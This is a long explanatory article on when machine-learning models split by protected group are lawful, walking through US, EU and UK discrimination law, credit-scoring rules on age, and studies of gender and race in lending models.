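# When separate prediction models for protected groups are permissible: disparate treatment in machine learning

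## Separate models per group and the two legal meanings of discrimination

A prediction model estimates how likely an event is for a particular person, using recorded facts about that person. Hospitals use such models to estimate the risk of a disease, lenders to estimate the risk that a borrower will not repay, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Developers build them from past cases and must decide early on which cases to pool. To predict heart disease, for example, a hospital can train one model on all its patients and use it for everyone, or it can train separate models for men and women and use each patient's sex to choose which one to run.

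Separate models for men and women are often more accurate than a single model, because the same symptom or blood pressure can mean a different risk in a man and in a woman. A single model has to compromise between the two, and if most of the past patients were men, the compromise will suit men better. But separate models can also give different answers for a man and a woman whose records are otherwise identical, solely because of their sex. American law calls treating people differently on such grounds disparate treatment and often forbids it, for instance in hiring. Machine-learning researchers commonly write that separate models are acceptable in healthcare but not in lending or sentencing. This rule of thumb doesn't account for which attribute the developer splits on or what the prediction is for, and both can change the answer.

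### Three ways to build the model

Anti-discrimination law restricts decisions based on protected attributes (also called sensitive attributes), such as race, age and sex, the attribute in this example. A developer can handle sex in three ways, and *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) presents each as a logistic regression, a standard method that computes a weighted score and converts it into a probability. Let x be the list of recorded facts about a patient and w a list of weights, one for each fact, so that the score is w·x. The function logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts any score t into a number between 0 and 1. Let s be the patient's sex, 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. A classifier is a model that sorts people into categories, here those who will fall ill and those who will not.

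- A group-blind classifier is one model for everyone that does not take the protected attribute as an input: h(x) = logistic(w·x).
- A coupled classifier is one model that takes the protected attribute as an input and shares its other parameters across groups: h(s, x) = logistic(w·x + w₀·s).
- Split classifiers are separate models, one per group, and the developer trains and uses each of them on its own group alone: hₛ(x) = logistic(wₛ·x).

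Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose smoking is the only fact on record. The group-blind score is −2.5, plus 1.5 for a smoker. The coupled score is −3, plus 1.5 for a smoker and plus 1 for a man. With split classifiers, a woman's score is −3, plus 2 if she smokes, and a man's is −2, plus 1 if he smokes. The predicted risks are then:

| Patient | Group-blind | Coupled | Split |
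|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, non-smoker | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Woman, smoker | 27% | 18% | 27% |
| Man, non-smoker | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Man, smoker | 27% | 38% | 27% |

In the coupled model, smoking adds the same amount to a man's score as to a woman's. The split models allow smoking to raise risk more steeply in women, which is why the two smokers have the same predicted risk, 27%, while the two non-smokers have different ones. The group-blind model does not use sex. If the record included height, the model would get some information about sex anyway, because height is a proxy for sex, meaning a permitted input that partly reveals a protected attribute.

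*Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example of the benefit of separate, or "decoupled", models. One input predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions, so a positive value means "yes" in the majority group and "no" in the minority. A linear model with shared weights cannot do better than 50% on both groups at once, even with group membership as an input, because it applies the same weight to the predictive input in both groups. Two separate models make no errors.

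In a footnote to the same paper, Dwork and colleagues note that splitting a linear model by group is equivalent to keeping one model and adding an interaction term between the protected attribute and every other input. More generally, split classifiers are equivalent to a single program that branches on the person's group, so a developer cannot avoid the legal question by combining them into one model. They add that some jurisdictions prohibit even different weights for different groups in tasks such as hiring.

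### One power station, two kinds of discrimination

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and the history of Duke Power's steam station at Draper, North Carolina, includes an example of each. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers there only in its Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the four other departments, which were all white. This is disparate treatment. In the usual wording, from the Supreme Court's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the employer treats some people "less favorably than others" because of a protected attribute such as race or sex.

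When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect on July 2, 1965, Duke Power dropped its old policy. It now required a high-school diploma for transfers out of the Labor Department, and both a diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests for new employees in other departments. None of these rules mentioned race. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

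Thirteen of the station's fourteen Black employees sued. The court of appeals found no racial purpose behind the new requirements, so it upheld them. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had prohibited both open discrimination and practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation," and that the employer had to show that a requirement was related to the job. Duke Power could not show this, because it had adopted the requirements without meaningful study, believing they would generally improve the workforce, and white employees who had never met them continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions.

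This was the first appearance of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule burdens one protected group more and lacks sufficient justification. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) notes that intent is irrelevant to such claims and that only some statutes allow them. The Court let employers keep a test on which one group did worse if they could show "business necessity," so unequal pass rates alone did not make a test unlawful.

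How much an employer has to show is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the part of the Justice Department that issues legal opinions to federal agencies, declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and point to an equally effective alternative that causes less of it. Duke Power's explanation, which failed in 1971, might well pass this test.

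The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, despite its title, describes the doctrine as still viable under the statute, which Congress amended in 1991. The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw its disparate impact guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

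None of this protects a developer who wants split classifiers, because they raise the question of disparate treatment, on which the current federal position is, if anything, stricter. The Justice Department objected to the guidelines because, in its view, they pressured employers to discriminate by race. An employer who trained separate models by race to even out the results would be discriminating in the way the department objects to.

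### What researchers mean by the same words

Machine-learning researchers have turned both legal terms into formulas. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) gives typical ones. Here ŷ is the model's output, x the recorded facts and z the protected attribute. A classifier is free of disparate treatment if P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x), meaning that once the facts in x are fixed, learning a protected attribute such as sex does not change the probability of any output. It is free of disparate impact if P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1), meaning that the same share of each group gets the positive output.

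Their illustration has six pedestrians, three men and three women, whom the police may stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The recorded facts are whether there is a bulge in the person's clothing and whether a crime scene is near. One of their classifiers flags two of the men and two of the women, so it has no disparate impact. But it does have disparate treatment, because it flags a woman with a bulge and no crime scene nearby and does not flag a man with the same record. Another classifier gives the same answer for any man and woman with the same record, but it flags all three men and only two of the women, so it has disparate impact.

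By this definition, a coupled or split model exhibits disparate treatment whenever its output changes with the attribute, and a group-blind model never does. Anyone can test for this by changing only the attribute and seeing whether the output changes. A court instead asks whether a person was treated worse because of the attribute and, if so, whether the law allows a justification. In employment cases, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), plaintiffs can start by showing that they had a protected trait, suffered an adverse action, and were otherwise qualified, and that someone without the trait was treated more favorably. A court may then infer intent to discriminate.

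The two tests disagree in several cases. For the non-smokers in the table, the split models put the man's risk at 12% and the woman's at 5%. The formula counts this as disparate treatment however the predictions are used, while a court's answer would depend largely on their use. If the hospital offers a preventive drug to patients with a risk above 10%, only the man gets it. But if the woman's 5% is correct, she would have benefited little from the drug, and it is hard to say that either of them is worse off. If an insurer sets premiums using the same predictions, the man pays more because of his sex.

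The formula can also miss discrimination that a court would recognize. An employer who picks a neutral-looking requirement to keep Black applicants out commits disparate treatment, even though a model built on that requirement is group-blind. The lower courts in *Griggs* looked for such a purpose and did not find one. The formulas also leave out justification. A test that measures ability to do the job can be lawful under *Griggs* despite unequal pass rates, but it fails the equation for disparate impact. Some statutes permit uses of a protected attribute that violate the equation for disparate treatment. A lender, for example, may consider an applicant's age within limits. So when a paper reports that a model "exhibits disparate treatment", it is describing the model's inputs and outputs, which does not establish that anyone has broken the law.

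### Where the healthcare claim comes from

Much of the machine-learning literature on separate models goes back to *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, which Dwork and colleagues first circulated in July 2017. The paper considers how to use a protected attribute well when using it is ethical and legal, a condition stated at the start of the abstract. In the introduction, Dwork and colleagues say that a full treatment of the pros and cons is beyond their expertise. They warn that someone could use the method to discriminate, and that treating group membership as a simple input is an oversimplification, since the information may be obscured and the groups ill-defined. They had no data on real protected groups for their experiments, so in each of 47 public datasets they used the first yes-or-no column as a stand-in for the protected attribute.

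Wang and colleagues, in a 2020 paper revised in 2022, filled in part of what Dwork and colleagues had left open. They wrote that disparate treatment can be illegal in hiring, but that in settings such as healthcare "it can be legal and ethical" to accept it for the sake of accuracy. They offer little support for this. Their example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's rule on age, concerns lending. The three articles they cite are all about race in medicine, and two have titles that suggest the opposite view. One includes the phrase "there is no baby in the bathwater", about racial categories in biomedical research, and the other includes "now is the time for a postracial medicine". Wang and colleagues did hedge their claim with "can be", and they concluded that developers should consider split classifiers only where these are ethical and legal and harm no group.

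The claim may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from health law and medical practice. The misplaced example does show that a statute allows the use of a protected attribute in lending, the field where researchers usually say such use is prohibited.

Anyone building or judging separate models for protected groups does best to start with the law, because greater accuracy does not make a prohibited use legal. The rules depend on the field and the attribute, so they differ among lenders, courts and hospitals. If separate models are lawful, the next question is whether more accurate predictions help the people they are about or only the institution using them. It then makes sense to measure how much accuracy the separate models add, which Wang and colleagues call the benefit-of-splitting, and to test whether any group gets a worse model than it would otherwise have had, which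 would violate what they call non-maleficence. If the law prohibits using the attribute, the developer has to find out how much of the gain a group-blind model can recover.

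## Finding which rule of law governs the model

Two organizations can run identical split classifiers, one lawfully and the other not. Suppose a developer trains separate models for men and women to predict who will injure their back at work. A state agency that uses the predictions to allocate places on a training course has to satisfy the Constitution. A private warehouse that uses them to decide whom to hire has to satisfy Title VII, and a warehouse in Lyon has to satisfy the French law that implements EU directives. The developer can usually find the governing rule by settling four points in order:

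1. Who deploys the model. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds state and local bodies, and courts read the Fifth Amendment as placing the same duty on the federal government. Private firms mostly answer to statutes alone. But when a private organization accepts federal money, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits it from discriminating by race, color or national origin, and courts then hold it to the constitutional standard.
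2. Which attribute the model uses. Courts review race most strictly, sex less so and age hardly at all. Statutes also cover different attributes. Title VII covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, while the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over.
3. Which statute covers the decision. Title VII governs hiring, pay and promotion, the Fair Housing Act governs home sales and rentals, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act governs loans, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act governs health programs. For race there is also a law dating from 1866, now known as Section 1981, which covers almost any private contract.
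4. Whether that law allows a justification, and for which kind of discrimination.

Under Title VII, an employer can defend a neutral test with unequal results by showing business necessity, but the statute expressly rules out that defense for intentional discrimination, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) points out. A good business reason may therefore justify a group-blind model but not separate models for protected groups. State law can be stricter than federal law, so a developer has to repeat the analysis for each state.

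### Race, sex and age under the Constitution

When a government body treats people differently, American courts ask how important its aim is and how closely the rule serves that aim. How much they demand depends on the attribute:

| Attribute | Level of review | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Strict scrutiny | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Sex | Intermediate scrutiny | The rule is substantially related to an important objective |
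| Age | Rational basis | The rule is rationally related to a legitimate interest |

The test for laws that treat men and women differently comes from the Supreme Court's *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma let women buy beer with 3.2% alcohol at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the difference as a traffic safety measure, citing 1973 arrests for driving under the influence. Police had arrested 427 men aged 18 to 20 (about 2%) and 24 women of the same age (0.18%), so young men were roughly 11 times as likely to be arrested. The Court accepted that traffic safety was important but still struck the law down.

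Justice Brennan called 2% "an unduly tenuous 'fit'". The law barred every young man from buying the beer, although police had arrested only one in fifty. In data science terms, the best yes-or-no prediction for any young person, male or female, is "no arrest", because both risks are far below 50%. Adding sex would not correct any errors, even though the difference between the sexes is real.

Brennan also noted that officers might arrest a reckless young man but escort a reckless young woman home. In a roadside survey in Oklahoma City, the share of drivers under 20 with a measurable amount of alcohol in their blood was 14.6% for men and 11.5% for women, a much smaller gap. The law banned only the sale of beer to young men, so a man of 19 could legally drink beer that a woman of 18 had bought for him. Even with perfect data, Brennan objected to letting statistics settle the matter, because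 states could then favor Jews and Italian Catholics, who had the lowest rates of problem drinking in studies.

How far *Craig v. Boren* applies to split classifiers is debatable. Oklahoma's law relied on sex and almost nothing else, while a split model uses sex to interpret many other facts about a person, and its developer can measure how much that helps. A state agency with such measurements would have a better case than Oklahoma had, but it would still have to explain why it couldn't record the traits that sex stands in for, such as muscle strength. Brennan wrote that when sex is a weak proxy for a trait, legislators must either write a neutral rule or provide a way to check whether the generalization holds in a particular case. The Court set a stricter standard in *United States v. Virginia* (1996), which opened the Virginia Military Institute to women. States now need an "exceedingly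 persuasive" justification for treating the sexes differently, and they may not rely on broad generalizations about what men and women are good at.

Some sex-based rules survive. In *Michael M. v. Superior Court* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that punished men, but not women, for sex with a minor. The justices in the majority accepted it as a means of preventing teenage pregnancy, a harm that falls directly only on women. That difference was biological and applied to everyone concerned, unlike a tendency to drink and drive found in 2% of young men. By analogy, a state hospital that used sex to predict a disease with a different biology in men and women would have a stronger legal defense than a police force that used sex to predict behavior.

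Using race is much harder to justify. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard, a private university that takes federal money, and at the University of North Carolina, a state body. Both had used race as one factor among many, roughly as a coupled classifier uses the protected attribute. Chief Justice Roberts found their aims, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure. He also criticized the categories, which grouped South Asian with East Asian applicants and had no clear place for people from the Middle East. Because places are limited, favoring some applicants disadvantages others. A lower court had found that Harvard's use of race cut the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%.

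Roberts wrote that, beyond university admissions, the Court had accepted only two interests as compelling enough to justify using race: remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. More accurate prediction is not among them. A developer could answer the complaint about vague aims, since a fall in the error rate is easy to measure. The complaint about categories is harder to answer, because a model trained on everyone recorded as "Asian" pools people whose risks may differ widely. The justices were not considering prediction models, and it is unsettled how their reasoning applies to a clinical one. But strict scrutiny seems easy to trigger. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) for the rule that it applies whenever race played a role in a government decision. Read literally, that would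 include one small race coefficient among hundreds of other weights.

The Constitution places few limits on government classifications by age. Massachusetts made its uniformed state police retire at 50, and Robert Murgia had passed a demanding physical examination four months before the state retired him. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the rule because fitness generally declines with age and the state could act on that pattern. Murgia lost even though he was in much the same position as the sober young men of Oklahoma. A public employer must still comply with the age discrimination statute, which is considerably stricter.

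### Employers and true averages

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power funded its pensions using what a data scientist would now call split classifiers. It relied on the difference between men's and women's mortality tables, which give the probability of dying at each age. Because women live longer on average, their pensions cost more, so the department made them contribute 14.84% more than men on the same salary. Women therefore took home less pay, but after retirement they received the same monthly pension as men.

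In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a pension plan that required women to contribute more than men because women as a class live longer. Justice Stevens accepted the statistics, which no one disputed. But Title VII protects each "individual" from discrimination, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women paid more without living longer, and no one could identify them in advance. The department argued that equal contributions would force men to subsidize women. Stevens answered that all group insurance involves such subsidies (unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones) and that Title VII has no general defense based on cost. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court also rejected a plan in which men and women contributed equally but women received smaller monthly pensions.

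*Manhart* is probably the most important American case on split classifiers in employment, because the employer lost even though its separate mortality tables for men and women were more accurate than a single table. A single table overestimates how long men will live and underestimates how long women will. Better data on women's average lifespan would not have helped the employer.

In 1991 Congress added a specific ban for tests to Title VII. Section 703(l) makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Before the ban, in the 1980s, the US Employment Service, a federal agency, reported aptitude scores as percentiles within each applicant's own racial group, a practice known as race-norming. Suppose women who score 50 on a screening test do the job as well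 as men who score 60. An employer who sets the pass mark at 50 for women and 60 for men violates section 703(l), even though the two marks predict the same performance.

Split classifiers do much the same thing in one step, since a man and a woman who give identical answers get different scores. Sex would be the only reason for the difference, so it looks like a weak defense for an employer to argue that each model is a separate test and that nobody altered its results. Courts have not settled how the ban applies to trained models.

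The law allows a few exceptions for sex. An employer may consider sex where it is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Race can never be such a qualification. Physical fitness tests may be another exception. The FBI required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees, and Jay Bauer, who managed 29, sued under both the general ban and section 703(l). In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016) a federal appeals court held that different standards are lawful if they reflect physiological differences and demand the same level of fitness from both sexes. That ruling might help an employer defend a sex-specific model of lifting capacity, but it is hard to see how it would help with a model of honesty or of how long a new employee will stay.

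Employers sometimes have the more sympathetic motive of avoiding a disparate-impact claim. New Haven, Connecticut, had this motive after 118 of its firefighters took promotion exams in 2003. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were all white. The city feared a lawsuit and discarded the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued it for disparate treatment.

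The firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding its promotion exam results won by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Justice Kennedy held that an employer may take such a race-based step only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Unequal pass rates alone were not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had not refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. He also reasoned from section 703(l) of Title VII that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it may not discard the test to get a better racial balance. An employer who replaced a group-blind hiring model with separate models by race, because the single model selected too few Black applicants, would therefore face both the strong-basis requirement and the ban on rescoring by race. Kennedy still allowed employers to consider, before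 giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU and UK

European law makes a similar division. Direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, means treating one person less favorably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organization cannot justify the rule as an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. For example, the German department store Bilka excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the EU's Court of Justice required the store to show that the exclusion met a real business need and was necessary to meet it. The Office of Legal Counsel now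 thinks an American employer should have to show much less.

Direct discrimination has no such general defense, even when it has a sound statistical basis. In 2001 British immigration officers began screening passengers bound for the UK at Prague airport. They questioned Roma passengers longer and more suspiciously than others because Roma were far more likely to claim asylum on arrival. By one calculation, a Roma passenger was 400 times as likely as a non-Roma passenger to be refused. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2004 that this was direct racial discrimination. Baroness Hale reasoned, much as Stevens had in *Manhart*, that the law requires officials to treat each person as an individual, even when a generalization about the person's group is true.

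Motive makes no difference to whether treatment is direct discrimination. Eastleigh council let people of state pension age swim free, meaning only to help pensioners. The pension age was 65 for men and 60 for women, so Mr James, aged 61, had to pay and his wife, also 61, did not. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because he would have swum free had he been a woman, even though the council had never asked anyone's sex. A developer who drops sex from a model but keeps an input that follows it exactly, as pension age did then, therefore remains exposed to a claim of direct discrimination.

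The exceptions are specific and depend on the attribute:

- Employers may rely on a genuine occupational requirement, as when a theater casts a role. Positive action to help a disadvantaged group is also lawful within limits.
- Age is the main attribute for which direct discrimination has a general justification. In the UK's Equality Act 2010 the test is whether the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives allow something similar in employment, and they do not cover age in other fields, where national law applies.
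- Providers may offer some services to one sex only, if they have a legitimate aim and the restriction is proportionate.

Even an age limit must be supported by evidence about the particular job. In *Wolf* (2010), the Court of Justice let Frankfurt refuse to recruit firefighters over 30, relying on medical data about how physical capacity declines with age. In *Vital Pérez* (2014), it rejected the same limit for local police officers in Oviedo, Spain, whose work was less physically demanding.

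The words "in a comparable situation" matter for medicine. The preamble to the EU's 2004 directive on sex discrimination in goods and services states that differences in healthcare resulting from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination, because the situations are not comparable. This is much better support for sex-specific clinical models than anything Wang and colleagues cited. The passage does not mention race. Data protection law also treats race differently from sex and age. The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibit processing data about racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, but place no such restriction on data about sex or age.

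### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact half of discrimination law. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the doctrine pushes organizations into race-based decisions, much the same reason the Justice Department later gave in its opinion. The order told agencies to give such cases low priority. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, which is critical of the order, it also told them to ask courts to lift existing consent decrees based on the theory. The National Association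 of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the order also asked the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

Most of the relevant agencies have since acted. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and a 2026 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did the same for credit. The Transportation Department rescinded its own provisions in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases too and argued that they exceed its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination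 Cases*). In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

The statutes have not changed. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes disparate impact from credit rules but acknowledges that the Supreme Court has recognized such claims under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, and that four justices did so under the age discrimination statute. Workers can still sue, and so can state and local agencies under their own laws. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep checking that their selection criteria are job-related. It also describes a rebuttal by former EEOC leaders, who consider disparate impact one of the few legal checks on automated hiring tools.

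The federal retreat lowers the risk of agency enforcement against a group-blind model with unequal results, but not against split classifiers, which raise the issue of disparate treatment. The EEOC's June 2026 enforcement plan expressly gives priority to disparate-treatment cases, according to Mayer Brown (2026). On June 30 the EEOC withdrew its almost 40-year-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans. The Supreme Court decisions that permit some of these plans still stand, as Husch Blackwell points out, but section 703(l) has no exception for such plans.

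The retreat may even deprive some employers of one of their few defenses. The *Ricci* defense covers a race-based step only if the employer has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. If courts adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's narrower view of disparate impact, fewer employers would lose such cases, so fewer could use the defense.

The intent to benefit a group that has suffered past discrimination does not help justify a split model either. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the extra burden that some lower courts had placed on plaintiffs from majority groups. A man who loses a job to a woman with an identical record because the employer scored them with different models can now sue on the same terms as a woman in the opposite position.

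## Lending and insurance: where scoring by group is barred and where it is allowed

In the United States, a lender may use separate credit models for applicants in their twenties and for older applicants, but not for women and men, even if the separate models predict repayment better. Both rules come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law. Regulation B, which details how lenders must comply, calls all of these grounds, including sex and marital status, "prohibited bases". The Federal Reserve wrote the regulation, and the CFPB took it over in 2011.

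### Why accuracy is no defense for models split by race or sex

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction, including approval, interest rates and credit limits. The ban applies to the information a lender uses, no matter how much accuracy that information would add. A coupled classifier violates it by including even one coefficient for sex, and split classifiers violate it if the lender uses an applicant's sex to choose a model. Similarly, the Los Angeles water department lost in *Manhart* even though its mortality tables were accurate.

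The regulation also bars lenders from using some group averages that could stand in for sex. A lender may not use statistics on how likely some category of people is to have children and earn less as a result. A lender that considers part-time earnings or a pension must judge how reliable that income is for the particular applicant.

A lender also can't get around the ban by using a substitute for sex. Under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, using a neutral criterion counts as disparate treatment if it works as a proxy and the lender meant it to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. A lender that trained a second model to guess each applicant's sex and fed the guess into the credit score would almost certainly violate this rule. Wanting to approve more women would be no excuse, because the commentary covers advantaging people as well as disadvantaging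 them. Income differs between men and women on average, but a lender that uses it simply to predict repayment is not using it as a proxy in this sense.

### The exception for age

Age is a prohibited basis too, but a lender may use it as a predictive variable on two conditions. The first is that the scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Roughly, the lender must build it from data on its own or comparable applicants from the recent past, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it from time to time. BankersOnline, a compliance site for banks, notes that only models that use age have to meet this definition.

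The other condition is that the model may not count age against applicants aged 62 or over, whom the regulation calls elderly. If a lender awards points by age band, the elderly must get at least as many as the most favored younger band. Suppose the lender's data support 10 points for applicants under 30, 25 for ages 30 to 49, 40 for ages 50 to 61 and 30 for ages 62 and over. The lender can use the first three figures but must raise the last to 40. Applicants under 30 have no such protection and can lose points for their age as long as the statistics are sound.

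The commentary also deals with lenders that divide applicants by age and score each group with its own scorecard, a table of points for facts about the applicant. These are split classifiers, with age as the attribute. Take an invented lender that approves anyone with 200 points or more and uses these two cards:

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 150 | 120 |
| No missed payment in two years | +50 | +70 |
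| Uses less than half of credit limit | +30 | +40 |

Three applicants, aged 25, 45 and 70, have never missed a payment but use most of their credit limit. The 25-year-old scores 200 on the younger group's card and gets the loan. The other two score 190 on the other card and do not. This system complies, even though the 70-year-old would have got the loan on the younger group's card. Under the commentary, a card does not count as scoring age if it covers a wide range of ages that includes the elderly. The commentary's own example is very similar, with one card for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else.

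A second lender also approves at 200 points but splits its applicants at 62:

| | Under 62 | 62 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 140 | 110 |
| No missed payment in two years | +60 | +60 |
| Uses less than half of credit limit | +30 | +30 |

With the same payment record and the same heavy use of credit, an applicant aged 61 scores 200 and an applicant aged 62 scores 170. Because one scorecard is only for the elderly, the system scores age, and the 30-point difference is a negative value. The lender has broken the rule even though its data may well show that older borrowers with this record default more often. Starting both scorecards at 140 would solve the legal problem, but it would also make them identical, so the lender would need only one.

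It is harder to say what happens when the weights differ, so that some older applicants do better on their own card and others do worse. The commentary prohibits a negative value for the elderly "as a class" and does not explain how to test for one. A cautious lender could score every applicant aged 62 or over on both cards and keep the higher result:

score(x) = max(s₆₂₊(x), s_under 62(x))

No older applicant would then lose points because of age. The scores would be somewhat too generous and therefore less accurate, but applicants usually care more about getting the loan than about an accurate estimate of their risk. The regulation allows this because it lets any credit system favor applicants aged 62 or over.

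A loan officer who decides case by case without such a system may consider age only to assess some other aspect of the applicant's finances. For instance, an elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5% down, because the applicant could die before repaying the loan and selling the house might not cover the debt. The same applicant might qualify with a larger down payment or a shorter loan.

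### How the ban affects women and Black borrowers

The ban on using sex may not protect women. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested this by simulating the same lender under different laws. They trained conventional statistical models and machine-learning models to decide who should get a loan, using records of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, a global consumer lender. One version of the lender could collect and use gender, as in Singapore. Another could collect it but not use it in individual decisions, as in the EU, and a third could do neither, as in the United States.

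In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, Ovchinnikov reports that taking gender out of lending models increased discrimination nearly 2.8-fold and cut profit by about 0.25%. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing men and women on positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants whom the lender was right to approve. If that share is higher for women, the lender has probably held women to a stricter standard and turned away some who would have repaid. In one simulation, according to the Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, a lender that used gender rejected 30 to 50% fewer women, while the rejection rate for men stayed the same.

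Ovchinnikov illustrates the mechanism with work experience. Suppose women repay more reliably than men with the same record, so that a woman with three years of experience is as good a risk as a man with five. About 80% of past borrowers worldwide are men, so a model without gender as an input learns mostly from men's records and requires five years of experience from everyone. Women tend to have less experience, so the model rejects many women who would have repaid.

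The study simulated one company's loans, and the result depends on women being better risks than their records suggest. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in real loans. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, they audited 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019, using a model that included neither race nor gender. They reasoned that if a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, so women were paying too much for the risk they posed.

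But loans to Black borrowers earned only 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that the platform was charging Black borrowers too little for their risk. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same inputs to find out why. The substitute was poorly calibrated for both women and Black borrowers, slightly overestimating women's risk of default and clearly underestimating that of Black borrowers. When a score is well calibrated, its predicted risks match observed default rates, so about 20 of every 100 borrowers given a 20% risk default.

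They then trained a second model that also used race and gender, and this one was well calibrated for every group. They estimated what would change if the platform adopted it:

| Group | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in average interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 | about 0 |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Black borrowers | −3 | +0.8 |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 | about 0 |

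So the same change would help women get loans but leave Black borrowers with fewer loans at higher prices. In these data, the argument that banning a protected attribute hurts the people it is meant to protect holds for sex but fails for race, at least if the borrower wants a cheap loan.

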